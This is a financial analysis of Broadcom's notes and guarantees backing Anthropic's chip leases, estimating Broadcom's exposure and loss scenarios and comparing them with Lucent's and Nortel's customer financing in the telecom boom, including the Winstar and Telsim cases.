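A refusal to lend would have mattered more. The banks insisted on a guarantee, which suggests that many would not have lent close to $43.5 billion on Anthropic's promise alone. In March, Anthropic did not yet have the $65 billion from its May funding round or the proceeds of its IPO. Without Broadcom's help, it would probably have signed a smaller contract or waited, and because chips were in short supply, it may have lost its place in the queue by waiting.

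By late November, however, Anthropic could have bought all the equipment in the two SPV deals outright. The equipment comes to about $98 billion, or 40% of Anthropic's roughly $248 billion. Buying it would have left much less for Anthropic's other commitments, nearly $450 billion of which fall due by the end of 2030. So some of the extra demand that Broadcom's support creates probably goes to other suppliers, such as Amazon, that Anthropic can now afford to pay.

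The notes themselves have probably created little demand over the full five years, since Anthropic hasn't needed them so far and may never use them all. The guarantees probably did more, mainly by letting Anthropic order earlier and on a larger scale. The lease as a whole seems to fall between the $70 and $100 cases, and it moves closer to $100 each time Anthropic raises money. A long fall in Anthropic's revenue would quickly change that estimate.

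### Does the financing show that capital is available?

Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, was more optimistic about the October deal. In the announcement by Broadcom and its partners, he said the deal proved that "there is capital available to finance such growth" and that Broadcom was "uniquely positioned to enable it".

The first part of his claim is true in the narrow sense that the lenders committed real money. But Broadcom supports the whole $43.5 billion first lien, so those lenders probably lose money only if Broadcom also fails to pay. Their participation mostly shows that banks trust Broadcom.

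The $19.5 billion second lien is a better test because Broadcom's support doesn't cover it. The June deal also had about $4.5 billion of unprotected notes and, according to Cape Fear Advisors, roughly $800 million of equity that would take the first losses. Together these put about $25 billion of outside money at risk on Anthropic and its chips, or a quarter of the two deals. That is substantial but far less than Tan's growth plans require.

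The second part of Tan's claim is hard to reconcile with the first. If lenders were willing to finance Anthropic's chips without Broadcom's help, Broadcom would have nothing to enable. It could sell the chips for cash and leave the risk to the lenders.

Anthropic's IPO supports Tan's case better than the deal he was praising does. Investors put in $91.6 billion without any guarantee from Broadcom, and they can lose all of it. Unlike ordinary lenders, they also share in the profits if Anthropic succeeds. Capital for AI was therefore available in November, but mostly from investors who wanted equity. Lenders who would collect only interest still wanted Broadcom to back most of the debt.

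## What Broadcom could lose

Lenders wanted that backing because it leaves Broadcom with much of the loss if Anthropic fails. Broadcom has up to $114.5 billion at risk through the notes and the two guarantees. It is very unlikely to lose close to that much, but it could conceivably lose $40 billion, about a year's profit at its 2026 pace.

Broadcom faces four risks:

- Anthropic doesn't repay the notes (credit risk).
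- The used chips fetch less than the debt that Broadcom has guaranteed (residual value risk).
- Anthropic stops ordering, and Broadcom loses the profit it expected on future chips.
- The chips lose value in the same circumstances in which Anthropic defaults, so several losses arrive together (wrong-way risk).

These losses don't have to coincide. Anthropic could repay every note while newer chips made the old ones nearly worthless, and Broadcom would lose money only on its guarantees. Or Anthropic could pay all its rent but order its next chips from Nvidia, and Broadcom would lose those sales. Ehsan (2026), in *Broadcom Is Lending One of Its Biggest Customers $42 Billion*, warned that if Anthropic stumbled, Broadcom would lose "both the sale and the loan". Ehsan wrote this in early October, before the $63 billion deal added a second guarantee.

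### Adding up the commitments

| Commitment | Ceiling | What would cause a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Notes from Anthropic | $42bn, before interest | Anthropic can't repay them |
| Support for the October SPV | About $43.5bn | The chips are worth less than the first-lien debt |
| Backstop for the June SPV | $29bn | Anthropic misses its rent and nobody takes over the racks at the same price |
| Total | $114.5bn | |

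The expected loss is far smaller than the total because Anthropic will probably pay. The rating agency KBRA has given Anthropic a BB+, one step below investment grade, based on selected company data, according to EconoTimes' *FT Reports Anthropic's BB+ Rating as Bloomberg Details $60 Billion Chip Financing* (2026). After the IPO, Wall Street managers expected a BB, one step lower, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic debt could receive junk rating, Wall Street predicts* (2026). Historically, roughly 6% of BB-rated companies have defaulted within five years. At that rate, a potential loss of $40 billion means an expected loss of $2.4 billion.

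Lenders seem more worried than that. The $4.5 billion slice of the June debt that Broadcom does not support trades at a yield of about 8.5%, according to the news site Forkast, while Broadcom paid about 4.4% on its own five-year bonds in January. If the gap of 4.1 percentage points only covered expected losses, and lenders would recover nothing in a default, they would be assuming a default risk of about 4% a year, or nearly 19% over five years. The true figure is probably lower, because lenders also charge for uncertainty and for holding debt that is hard to sell. But Anthropic isn't a typical BB company, and few companies of any rating have promised to spend 13 times their annual revenue.

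The three ceilings are also unlikely to apply at the same time. The guarantees are largest near the start of the leases, before rent has repaid much debt, while the notes build up towards the end. The next table assumes that both leases start on the same day and last five years, that rent steadily pays off the October first-lien debt at 7% interest, that the June exposure falls in a straight line, and that Anthropic issues the notes at an even pace.

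| Years into the leases | October support | June backstop | Notes with interest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $43.5bn | $29.0bn | $0 | $72.5bn |
| 1 | $36.0bn | $23.2bn | $8.7bn | $67.9bn |
| 3 | $19.2bn | $11.6bn | $28.6bn | $59.4bn |
| 5 | $0 | $0 | $52.3bn | $52.3bn |

On these assumptions, Broadcom's exposure peaks at $72.5 billion and then falls. If Anthropic used the notes as early as possible, the peak would be about $94 billion, after 21 months. It could reach about $107 billion if the October SPV also repaid none of its first-lien debt before the end of the lease. So $114.5 billion is a poor estimate of the risk at any one time, but Broadcom's exposure could come close to it if the contracts let the SPV repay that debt late.

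Adding the ceilings probably also counts some of the same rent twice. If Anthropic paid about $25 billion of the rent on the October equipment with notes and Broadcom supplied the cash instead, that cash would repay some of the debt that Broadcom guarantees. Broadcom's exposure would move from the guarantee to the notes. The June and October guarantees appear to cover different equipment, so those two can be added together.

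Interest, by contrast, could raise Anthropic's debt to Broadcom well above $42 billion, as the table's last row shows. But losing $10.3 billion of accumulated interest would hurt Broadcom less than losing the same amount of rent, because all Broadcom gave up to earn the interest was the use of the money while it waited for repayment.

### Could Broadcom afford it?

The table compares the total of the three ceilings with what Broadcom had on 2 August, according to its latest balance sheet, published in September (Broadcom, 2026).

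| Measure | Amount | $114.5bn as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | $24.0bn | 4.8 |
| Debt | $59.4bn | 1.9 |
| Shareholders' equity | $99.7bn | 1.15 |
| Free cash flow, latest quarter | $13.7bn | 8.4 |
| Free cash flow, first three quarters | $31.9bn | 3.6 |

Cash flow matters more here than equity. Broadcom's assets include $97.8 billion of goodwill, the premium it paid for companies it acquired, and it can't use goodwill to pay a bank. At the latest quarter's pace, Broadcom would need about 25 months to generate $114.5 billion, and longer if it kept paying its dividend of about $3.1 billion a quarter.

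Broadcom could also borrow or sell shares. At its 1 October share price of $343.64, the company was worth about $1.6 trillion, so the full $114.5 billion was about 7% of its market value. The share price would presumably be much lower by the time Broadcom needed the money, but one bad customer still wouldn't easily bankrupt the company.

### Two ways Anthropic could fail

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom's loss is roughly

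N × (1 − q) + the larger of (D − V) and 0

N is the amount Anthropic owes on the notes, and q is the share of that amount Broadcom recovers. D is the guaranteed debt still outstanding, and V is what the chips sell for. The formula ignores selling costs and assumes the guaranteed lenders have first claim on the sale proceeds.

Suppose Anthropic has drawn $20 billion of notes, Broadcom recovers nothing on them, and $30 billion of guaranteed debt is outstanding.

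| Chips sell for | Loss on notes | Loss on guarantees | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25bn | $20bn | $5bn | $25bn |
| $10bn | $20bn | $20bn | $40bn |

These amounts roughly fit a failure three years into the leases. On the earlier schedule, the guaranteed debt would then be about $31 billion, and Anthropic would have used about 70% of the notes the schedule assumes.

Even the $25 billion sale is a bad result. The two SPVs are paying about $98 billion for their equipment, so the equipment would have lost about three-quarters of its value in three years, or about 37% a year. To sell for only $10 billion, it would have to lose about 53% a year. If it lost 28% a year, it would still be worth about $37 billion after three years, and Broadcom would lose only the $20 billion of notes.

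At the moment of default, Broadcom would owe less cash than it lost in total, because writing off the notes requires no payment, though it might already have spent cash covering the rent they replaced. It would owe the lenders $5 billion if the chips sold for $25 billion, and $20 billion if they sold for $10 billion. Paying $20 billion would use up most of its current cash, unless the contracts let Broadcom pay over time by taking over the leases.

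Broadcom's profit on the original sales would offset part of the loss, as a carmaker's margin does when it repossesses a car. If the SPVs paid Broadcom the whole $98 billion, a $40 billion loss would leave it with $58 billion. It would at least break even if the equipment had cost it no more than 59% of the selling price. But if another customer would have paid cash for the equipment, Broadcom could have made its profit without taking the loss.

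### When everything goes wrong together

Why Anthropic failed would largely determine which of the two losses Broadcom suffered. If Anthropic's models fell behind and its customers moved to Google or OpenAI, its rivals would need more computing power and might pay well for used chips. Broadcom could also sell some of the new chips meant for Anthropic to other buyers. A sale for $25 billion or more would be plausible.

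Alternatively, businesses might decide that AI isn't worth what they pay for it. Anthropic would then run short of money just as other AI companies were trying to sell their chips, and a $10 billion sale would be much more likely. A mortgage lender in a mining town has the same problem. If the mine closes, borrowers lose their jobs and their houses lose value, so the collateral is worth least when the lender needs it.

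For example, assume a 6% chance of default and a one-in-five chance that the chips would sell for $10 billion rather than $25 billion. If Anthropic's default were unrelated to the chip price, the chance of a $40 billion loss would be 1.2%. But if weak demand caused four out of five defaults, and always pushed the price down to $10 billion, the chance would be 4.8%. The expected loss would rise by only a third, from $1.7 billion to $2.2 billion, but a $40 billion loss would become four times as likely.

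The notes have a similar problem because Anthropic decides when to use them. It can pay cash and use few notes or none while it has plenty of money, but it will want to use as many as it can if it is running out. Broadcom's exposure would therefore tend to grow as Anthropic's finances weakened. The contract limits this by restricting the notes after certain defaults, but a company can become very weak before it misses a payment.

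Broadcom would lose Anthropic's orders on top of the $25 billion or $40 billion. Tom's Hardware reported that Mizuho analysts expected Broadcom to get $42 billion of AI revenue from Anthropic in 2027. If half of that were profit, losing all of it would cost Broadcom $21 billion that year. Broadcom would also still be bound by many of its purchase commitments to suppliers, which totaled $128.1 billion in May. Other customers could use some of the parts if only Anthropic failed, but they would be cutting their own orders if AI demand collapsed.

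A general downturn would also reduce the income that Broadcom needs to pay for this. AI chips brought in $16.7 billion of its $29.6 billion of revenue in the quarter to 2 August. In the same quarter a year earlier, before most of its recent AI growth, Broadcom's total revenue was $16.0 billion and its free cash flow was $7.0 billion. If a slump took it back to those levels, it would need about 17 months to generate $40 billion of free cash flow. Broadcom might have to cut its dividend, but it could probably survive.

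### What could reduce the loss

Most of the protections work best when the rest of the AI industry is healthy. Anthropic's restricted cash is an exception because a deposit keeps its dollar value in a downturn. KSL reported that the deposit relates to the notes, so it may not cover anything Broadcom pays under the guarantees. It may also be too small to help much. A $2 billion deposit, for example, would cut a $40 billion loss by only 5%, and Broadcom could not rely on a struggling Anthropic to add to it.

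Broadcom's right to bring in a financing partner protects it only if the partner commits early. A bank or fund that agreed today to buy $20 billion of future notes, with no right to recover its losses from Broadcom, would halve the $40 billion loss. If Broadcom waited until a downturn, it might have to sell those notes for 50 cents on the dollar. Selling might still be sensible, but Broadcom would lose $10 billion for certain.

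Conversion into shares is even less useful in a crisis. If $20 billion of notes converted at the IPO price of $83, Broadcom would get about 241 million shares. At $40 a share, they would be worth less than $10 billion, and Broadcom would be better off remaining a creditor. In a bankruptcy, shareholders usually get nothing until all creditors have been repaid. The right to convert therefore does little to reduce Broadcom's losses, and conversion could increase them if Anthropic can force it.

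The main protection for the guarantees is that other companies could reuse the chips. That protection depends heavily on Google, because it owns both the TPU design and the software that runs on it. Google already uses TPUs in large numbers and could take Anthropic's racks with little retraining. Another company might have to adapt its software first. If Google were the only serious bidder, it could offer a low price even in a strong market. In a weak market, it might have plenty of idle TPUs of its own.

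The junior lenders in both deals also give Broadcom some protection. The October deal has a $19.5 billion second lien, and in the June deal Apollo holds the first loss, according to Cape Fear Advisors, though it also buys some of the senior notes that Broadcom guarantees. The two scenarios above already assume that Broadcom is repaid before these investors. They can't pull their money out in a downturn because the SPVs will have spent it on chips, but the protection it provides shrinks as the chips lose value.

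Anthropic's own resources are probably Broadcom's best protection for the next two years. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed the day before the company priced its shares, describes a plan to sell 801 million shares at $70 to $78 each, for about $56 billion to $63 billion. The company raised $91.6 billion instead, and now has roughly $248 billion. Its commitments had grown only slightly by the final count, to $900.9 billion. Radar Digital reports that $70.7 billion of that is due in the year after September 2026.

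Anthropic would still have this money in a downturn in 2027. A downturn in 2029 is more worrying, because Anthropic might have spent most of it by then. If its revenue fell to half its present pace, or about $34 billion a year, it would be $82 billion a year short of its average payments for 2028 to 2030, even before paying salaries. Its current cash would cover that shortfall for three years, but only if none of it had been spent. Anthropic could cancel or delay some commitments, but it would also struggle to raise more money from investors who had just lost a lot on AI.

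### What investors and rating agencies made of it

Investors reacted mildly to the loan. Broadcom's shares fell 2.15% to $343.64 in the session after Reuters reported it, which took about $36 billion off the company's market value. The loan alone would justify that drop only if investors expected Broadcom to lose nearly all of the $42 billion, so other news or ordinary trading probably explains much of it.

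The shares then rose 4.2% on the day after Broadcom announced the $63 billion deal, according to a Fortune report that AiSeek's *Broadcom Arranges $63 Billion Financing for Anthropic Chip Access* (2026) cites. This added about $66 billion to Broadcom's market value, more than the deal's full value. The rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the deal, because the investment firm D.A. Davidson also upgraded the stock from neutral to buy and raised its price target from $350 to $400. In its other report on the deal, AiSeek cites CNBC figures showing that 48 of the 51 analysts covering Broadcom already rated it a buy or strong buy. But the shares had been down nearly 5% for the year before the rise, so investors had some doubts that the analysts didn't share.

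Robert Leitao's remark about a "concentrated bet" on two companies applies particularly well to Broadcom, because it is also developing custom chips with OpenAI, under a plan for 10 gigawatts of them. OpenAI's orders would be a good hedge if Anthropic lost its customers to OpenAI, but not if neither company could earn enough to pay for its chips.

Moody's, another rating agency, had a similar concern about Broadcom's guarantees. According to the October report on KSL, it described Broadcom as one of the strongest large technology companies but warned that the risk would increase if Broadcom did several such deals in a short period to meet AI developers' needs. Broadcom had by then done two in less than five months. In August, it was reportedly seeking more (Deutscher, 2026, *Broadcom reportedly seeking up to $100B in debt financing*).

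Moody's does not appear to have changed Broadcom's rating since then, even after AI shares fell sharply in November. This is reasonable, because a fall in share prices doesn't by itself stop Anthropic from paying its rent, and Anthropic raised a lot of money that same month. A third or fourth guarantee would be a better reason for a downgrade.

Broadcom's plans suggest that Moody's was right to worry. Broadcom supported about 74% of the money raised in the June and October deals. The 20 gigawatts that it wants to enable for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028 would cost about $700 billion at the June deal's price. If Broadcom supported the same share of that, it would be guaranteeing more than $500 billion, or five times its equity. No lender should put much faith in such a guarantee, so Broadcom will have to persuade others to take more of the risk or settle for less growth.

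## How telecom equipment makers' lending to customers ended

Telecom equipment makers in the late 1990s also needed other lenders to take on the risk of their customers' debts. Lucent, Nortel and Cisco sold switches, optical equipment and routers to new telephone and internet companies, and lent some of them the money to pay. Lucent and Nortel expected to sell many of these loans to banks. In 2000 and 2001, the banks stopped buying the loans and many borrowers ran out of cash. Equipment sales also fell so far that the lost sales hurt the equipment makers more than the bad loans did.

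### Why the equipment makers lent

The US Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened local telephone service to competition. Start-ups known as competitive local exchange carriers raised money by selling bonds and shares and began building networks, usually long before they had enough customers to cover the cost. Lucent, the former equipment arm of AT&T, competed for the start-ups' orders with the Canadian company Nortel and with Cisco, the largest maker of the routers that direct internet traffic.

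Lucent Technologies said in its annual report, *Form 10-K* (2001), that some customers wouldn't consider a bid unless the supplier arranged or provided long-term financing. Nortel Networks similarly blamed competition for the growth of its lending in 1999 and 2000 in its *Form 10-K* for 2001.

Credit also helped Lucent reach its sales targets. In the same annual report, Lucent described its credit reviews as "disciplined", but Martina Hund-Mejean, who joined as treasurer around the end of 2000, found that the sales team had pushed the finance department aside. Treasury & Risk (2002) reported that salespeople ignored warnings about customers' credit and offered enough financing to keep revenue growing at the double-digit rates investors liked. The court record on Winstar, one of Lucent's biggest borrowers, supports her account, although a new treasurer has some reason to emphasize the problems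 she inherited.

The loans seemed cheap because the lenders didn't plan to keep them. If a supplier lends $100 million and soon sells the loan to a bank for $98 million, it has paid only $2 million for the order. Until 2001, Nortel regularly transferred both loans and promises of future loans to others.

| | Financing committed | Of which drawn | Annual sales | Committed, as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
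| Lucent, September 2000 | $8.1bn | $2.0bn | $28.8bn | 28% |
| Lucent, September 2001 | $5.3bn | $3.0bn | $21.3bn | 25% |
| Nortel, December 2000 | $5.2bn | $1.1bn | $28.0bn | 18% |
| Nortel, December 2001 | $2.1bn | $0.5bn | $17.5bn | 12% |

Lucent's sales figure comes from The Register's *$8.8bn loss but Lucent predicts return to profit in 2002* (2001), which reported a 26% fall to $21.3 billion. Nortel's sales figure comes from CRN's *Nortel Reports Sharp Revenue Drop; New CEO Eyes Recovery*. Lucent's financing figure includes guarantees, while Nortel's subtracts the losses it already expected.

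The drawn amounts were small in 2000, at 7% of Lucent's sales and 4% of Nortel's. They understate the two companies' lending during the boom because they exclude loans that customers had repaid or banks had bought. Winstar alone repaid Lucent about $1.2 billion in May 2000. Even so, most of Lucent's customers were clearly paying with money that Lucent had not lent them.

### When the banks stopped buying

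Many of the carriers relied on investors for the money to repay equipment makers. Lucent expected Winstar to repay its loans by borrowing from other lenders or selling shares, according to evidence at a later trial. A carrier in this position could repay without making a profit, as long as somebody was willing to put in more money.

Technology shares started falling in March 2000, and investors gradually lost interest in companies that were years from making money. The carriers could no longer repay their suppliers or afford new equipment, and the suppliers could no longer sell the loans. The loans went bad just as the lenders' sales fell, which was wrong-way risk on a large scale.

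The lenders' own credit suffered too. By August 2001 all three major agencies rated Lucent below investment grade. It could no longer issue commercial paper, the short-term debt that large companies sell to fund daily operations. Nortel kept its investment-grade ratings through 2001, but it too was effectively shut out of the commercial paper market.

Lucent cut its total commitments by $2.8 billion in the year to September 2001, yet the amount customers had drawn rose by half. It had reserved $2.1 billion against the $3.0 billion drawn, which means it expected to lose about 70% of that money. Nortel's unused commitments shrank partly because customers failed to meet the conditions for borrowing. This is some evidence that the default clauses in Anthropic's agreement with Broadcom, which would similarly restrict new notes, could limit further lending. But such clauses don't protect loans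 already made, and Nortel's reserves rose from 29% of its drawn loans to 66% in a year.

### Lucent and Winstar

Winstar sold telephone and internet service to businesses. It put radios and antennas on their roofs to send signals to a nearby hub, instead of running a cable to every building. Its dealings with Lucent are unusually well documented because they ended in court. The details here come mainly from a bankruptcy judge's findings after a 21-day trial (Rosenthal, 2005, *Shubert v. Lucent Technologies Inc. (In Re Winstar Communications, Inc.)*) and from the appeal ruling (Sloviter, 2009, *In re Winstar Communications, Inc.*).

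In October 1998, after three weeks of negotiations, Lucent gave Winstar a $2 billion credit line and took a claim on nearly everything Winstar owned. Winstar agreed to buy at least 65% of its equipment and services from Lucent in the first year and 70% after that. The surcharges for falling short were at most $3 million a year, which was small next to the credit line. Lucent also had to finance other companies' products where its own weren't good enough. Winstar's credit was therefore less strictly circular than Anthropic's loan, which can be spent only on Broadcom's rent.

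Part of the arrangement was circular. Lucent had promised to build the whole network but didn't have the skills, so it hired a Winstar subsidiary to do the work. Lucent lent Winstar money, Winstar paid it to Lucent, and Lucent paid it to the subsidiary. About $325 million reached the subsidiary this way between January 1999 and October 2000.

Lucent gained little from this, because under accounting rules it couldn't count the payments as revenue. Winstar benefited more, since it could record the work as an investment instead of an immediate expense. Lucent kept paying even though the banks it consulted in 1999 were "very negative" about financing these services, and it worried that it would have to sell the loan at a steep discount.

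In May 2000 Winstar repaid the roughly $1.2 billion it owed Lucent, using loans from a new $1.15 billion facility provided by a group of banks and money from other investors. Lucent could have stopped lending then without a loss on the loan, but it opened another $2 billion credit line the same day. Winstar could owe up to $1 billion of this at a time. Lucent wanted to keep a good customer and accepted weaker collateral, mostly the equipment that its new loans paid for.

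#### Quarter-end sales

Winstar's purchases from Lucent were on average eight times as large in the last month of a quarter as in other months. Judge Rosenthal found that Lucent arranged many of these deals to close gaps in its revenue, and that Winstar knowingly helped. Winstar paid for goods it didn't need, some of which never left Lucent's warehouse.

The worst case was a software sale to Winstar in September 2000. Lucent first proposed $25 million. Within nine days the deal had grown to $135 million, at list price, though Winstar's contract entitled it to a discount. David Ackerman, a Winstar executive, had told his boss that he could get close to Lucent's target "without being totally stupid". Less than $20 million of the software had any value to Winstar.

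Winstar didn't have $135 million to spare for the software, so Lucent promised it credits that would arrive before the payments fell due. In a deal very close to round-tripping, Lucent in effect gave Winstar the money to buy the software and then reported nearly the whole amount as revenue for the quarter.

The same month, executives from both companies met Bank of New York officers, hoping the bank would buy Winstar's debt. Financial markets fell sharply that day, and the bank didn't buy the debt.

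#### The last loan and the bankruptcy

The September purchases pushed Winstar's debt to Lucent above $500 million, which gave Lucent the right to send a notice demanding that Winstar refinance the loan elsewhere. Judge Rosenthal compared such a notice to "a financial death knell". Lucent deliberately withheld it while others put new money into Winstar.

On 7 December 2000 Winstar received $200 million from Siemens, a competitor of Lucent, and $270 million from equity investors. Its contract with Lucent required it to hand over any increase in its bank loans, which included the Siemens money. Winstar asked to keep at least half. Lucent threatened to stop lending, and Winstar paid it $188.2 million the same day.

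In March 2001 Lucent refused to pay about $62 million for the subsidiary's latest work. Winstar filed for bankruptcy on 18 April and blamed the refusal. Lucent made things worse, but Winstar probably would have failed anyway, because it needed far more than $62 million and nobody was lending to companies like it. The telephone company IDT bought most of Winstar's business that December for about $42.5 million. The court found that Winstar had held roughly $3 billion of assets a year earlier.

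#### How Lucent lost its place in the queue

Lucent claimed nearly $1 billion from what was left of Winstar. Judge Rosenthal instead ordered Lucent to return the $188.2 million and pay the disputed $62 million. He also ranked Lucent's remaining claims behind those of Winstar's other creditors.

A bankruptcy trustee can normally recover only payments made in the 90 days before a bankruptcy, because a failing company shouldn't favour one creditor over the rest. Winstar had paid Lucent 132 days before its bankruptcy, but the limit is a year for payments to an "insider", such as a director or close relative. Lucent argued that it had only driven a hard bargain. The appeals court held that a lender can be an insider without actually controlling the borrower, if the two are close and don't deal at arm's length. Lucent had used its loans to make Winstar buy things it didn't need, so it had to return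 the money.

The ruling matters to any supplier that lends to a customer, including Broadcom. Insisting on repayment is normal for a bank, but a supplier that uses its loan to force sales can be repaid after creditors who lent on worse terms. Nothing public suggests that Broadcom has pushed Anthropic to buy anything, and Anthropic would be much harder to pressure than Winstar was.

### What the SEC accused Lucent of

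Lending to Winstar was legal but unwise. In a statement, the US securities regulator (SEC, 2004) accused Lucent of improperly counting about $1.148 billion of revenue and $470 million of pre-tax income in fiscal 2000. The revenue was about 4% of that year's sales.

The SEC alleged that Lucent employees made promises to customers that they kept out of the contracts. In at least ten transactions, they offered credits, side agreements or other incentives and failed to disclose some of them. Lucent then recorded revenue too early, or recorded revenue that accounting rules did not allow at all. One of these transactions was the Winstar software deal, which the SEC valued at $125 million, slightly less than the contract price.

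Suppose Lucent lends a carrier $100 million to buy switches, expects to be repaid and tells investors about the loan. Lucent can count the $100 million as a sale even if the carrier later fails. But if a salesperson secretly promises to refund $60 million, Lucent has sold at most $40 million of switches, and reporting $100 million is false whether the carrier pays in cash or on credit. Customer loans and secret refunds often appear together because a salesperson under pressure can use either to meet a quarterly sales target.

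Lucent settled without admitting or denying the charges. It paid a $25 million penalty for failing to cooperate with the investigation, partly because its lawyer had told *Fortune* that the Winstar booking was a "failure of communication". In the Winstar appeal, Lucent conceded that its accounting for the software was improper.

### Telsim, where the borrower was the fraud

Motorola lent $2 billion and Nokia lent $800 million to finance Telsim, a Turkish mobile operator controlled by the wealthy Uzan family, according to Courthouse News' *Court OK's $1 Billion Award To Motorola*. They got back only about $205 million, or 7% of the total, according to vLex's *Choice of Law*.

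The lenders held Telsim shares as security, and the family weakened that security by diluting the shares. For example, if a lender holds 60 of a company's 100 shares and the owners issue 200 more to themselves, the lender's stake falls from 60% to 20%.

In *Motorola Credit Corp. v. Uzan* (2003), Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal court in Manhattan found that the Uzans had obtained the loans by fraud, and he awarded more than $4 billion in damages. Rakoff concluded in his *Opinion and Order* that they had siphoned more than a billion dollars of the lenders' money to themselves and other entities they controlled. An appeals court set aside part of the judgment but later upheld $1 billion of punitive damages for Motorola.

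Telsim had many real customers, and the Turkish state eventually seized it and sold it to Vodafone for about $4.6 billion. A lender can therefore be right about demand and still lose most of its money. Fraud seems a much smaller risk for Broadcom, whose borrower has just gone public and publishes its accounts. But Telsim is a reason not to treat every telecom loss as evidence of a bubble.

### The loans cost less than the lost sales

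Lucent set aside $2.2 billion for bad debts and customer loans in fiscal 2001. About $1.3 billion of that related to three projects, including Winstar's and one for One.Tel, a failed Australian mobile operator. Lucent set aside another $1.3 billion in 2002 and recovered $223 million in 2003. Its net cost over the three years was about $3.3 billion, which includes ordinary unpaid bills as well as loans.

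Its sales fell much further, from $28.8 billion in fiscal 2000 to $21.3 billion in 2001 and $12.3 billion in 2002, according to Associated Press' *Lucent Reports Net Loss of $2.81 Billion in Fourth Quarter* (2002). If sales had stayed at their 2000 level, Lucent would have sold $24 billion more over the two years. At an illustrative gross margin of 40%, that is $9.6 billion of lost profit, almost three times the cost of the bad debts.

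This comparison somewhat understates how much the loans mattered. Some of the 2000 sales existed only because Lucent had financed them, so they were never going to last. Lucent also sold its optical fibre business in November 2001, which reduced its later revenue, and it had fallen behind Nortel in fast optical equipment. Still, Nortel's sales fell by $10.5 billion in 2001 even though it had the better products, while its reserves for customer loans rose by only about $450 million.

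A supplier can be hurt without large loan losses, as Cisco was. Its sales rose 18% to $22.3 billion in fiscal 2001, but demand collapsed partway through the year. Cisco had stockpiled parts and committed to buying more because they had been scarce. It took a $2.25 billion charge, about a tenth of that year's sales, for inventory it no longer expected to use. Sales fell to $18.9 billion the next year.

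Broadcom has taken a similar risk for similar reasons. In May it had $128.1 billion of purchase commitments, more than a year's sales. If a tenth of the parts it had agreed to buy became useless, it would lose $12.8 billion, even if Anthropic repaid every note. Cisco at least had no large debts and could absorb its loss.

### Lucent and Broadcom compared

The Broadcom figures below are based on its expected fiscal 2026 sales of about $106 billion. The 108% figure assumes every ceiling is reached at the same time, while 68% is the estimated peak under the even repayment schedule used earlier.

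| | Lucent around 2000 | Broadcom in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer financing, as a share of annual sales | 28% committed, 7% drawn | 108% committed, about 68% at the estimated peak |
| Number of borrowers | Many, but three projects caused over half of the 2001 provisions | One |
| Revenue of the borrower | Winstar: about $760m in 2000 | Anthropic: about $68bn a year at its third-quarter pace |
| Use of the equipment | Winstar never needed much of what it bought in 2000 | Anthropic is short of computing power, but these chips mostly arrive from 2027 |
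| Resale value | About $244m of Winstar's Lucent equipment sold for "pennies on the dollar" | Untested; Google is the most likely buyer |
| Rank of the debt | First claim on nearly all of Winstar's assets until May 2000, then mostly on the financed equipment | Unclear for the notes; junior lenders absorb losses before Broadcom's guarantees do |
| Lender's own finances | Used up $2.2bn of cash in the last quarter of 2000; junk-rated by August 2001 | Generated $13.7bn of free cash flow in its latest reported quarter |

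The most worrying comparison is that, relative to sales, Broadcom's financing is about four times as large as Lucent's was. Lucent's real exposure was even smaller, because its commitments included loans that customers could not yet draw. But Broadcom earns plenty of cash, and it would take a far bigger loss to shut it out of the debt markets than it took to shut out Lucent.

Lending to many borrowers protected Lucent less than it should have, because so many of them depended on the same investors. Broadcom's single borrower, Anthropic, sells to a very wide range of businesses, but one bad decision there could hurt Broadcom in a way that one carrier's mistake could not hurt Lucent.

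Anthropic's revenue is about 90 times Winstar's, but Broadcom has also promised far more than Lucent did, so the two commitments are similar relative to the borrower's revenue. The May 2000 credit line let Winstar owe Lucent up to $1 billion at a time, about 1.3 times its annual revenue. Broadcom's estimated peak exposure is $72.5 billion, about 1.1 times Anthropic's annual revenue. The bigger difference is that Winstar was losing money heavily and already owed other lenders billions, while Anthropic roughly breaks even on its operations and has ample cash.

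#### Fibre, radios and chips

Fibre from the telecom boom, which people often contrast with AI chips that age in a few years, stayed useful for decades but did little for the lenders. Much of the fibre laid around 2000 eventually carried traffic, but the companies that bought bankrupt networks cheaply got most of the benefit. Much of what Lucent financed also wasn't fibre. Winstar's network consisted largely of radios, switches and other electronics, and its long-distance fibre came mostly from other suppliers.

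For a lender, the fast ageing of chips is therefore less of a change from 2000 than it seems. A guarantee on five-year-old racks carries some of the same risk as a loan on Winstar's radios, or a lease on the old mainframes that ruined the computer leasing companies.

The fast ageing of AI chips could help Broadcom's sales recover after a slump. Carriers with unused fibre could go years without laying more, whereas an AI company's surplus chips would be outdated within a few years, and it would have to buy new ones if demand had returned by then. Broadcom might lose more on its guarantees than a lender with fibre as collateral, but it might also get new orders sooner.

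### The argument over the comparison

Jim Chanos, an investor known for betting against Enron, compared Nvidia with Lucent in 2025 because Nvidia was putting money into loss-making customers that then ordered its chips. Nvidia rejected the comparison in a memo to analysts that November, saying that it didn't rely on vendor financing to increase revenue and that its customers paid in 53 days on average.

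Broadcom can't fully use that defence because of its notes and guarantees. The SPVs pay promptly, but only because Broadcom supports them. Chanos's argument about Nvidia therefore applies more to Broadcom than to Nvidia.

In *Circular Financing* (2025), the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz calculated that Nvidia's planned investments were more than twice as large, relative to its revenue, as Lucent's customer financing had been. But he pointed out that Nvidia's largest customers, such as Microsoft and Google, earn enormous amounts of cash. This is less reassuring for Broadcom's guarantees, because Anthropic doesn't yet earn that much.

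The analogy is strongest on how the borrower would repay. Winstar's lenders needed new investors to arrive before the money ran out. Anthropic's bills from late 2027 are also well above its current revenue, so it needs much more growth or capital. If neither came, Anthropic would stop ordering chips while struggling to pay for the old ones, and Broadcom would have both bad debts and lost sales, as Lucent did. This could happen without fraud or fake demand, neither of which was involved in most of the telecom equipment makers' lost sales.

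The best argument against comparing Anthropic's loan to the telecom loans is that Anthropic already has paying customers and has been short of the computing power to serve them. Winstar was buying software it didn't want so that its lender could report a better quarter. Anthropic has also already raised much of its funding, while Winstar was still trying to raise its own.

In an October article on the loan, Ehsan asked whether the deal turns cash into guaranteed revenue or shifts the borrower's risk onto Broadcom's shareholders. Lucent's lending did both, bringing in real orders for a while and then leaving shareholders with the bad debts. Sales that a supplier finances can be genuine and still be a poor guide to what the same customers will buy two years later.

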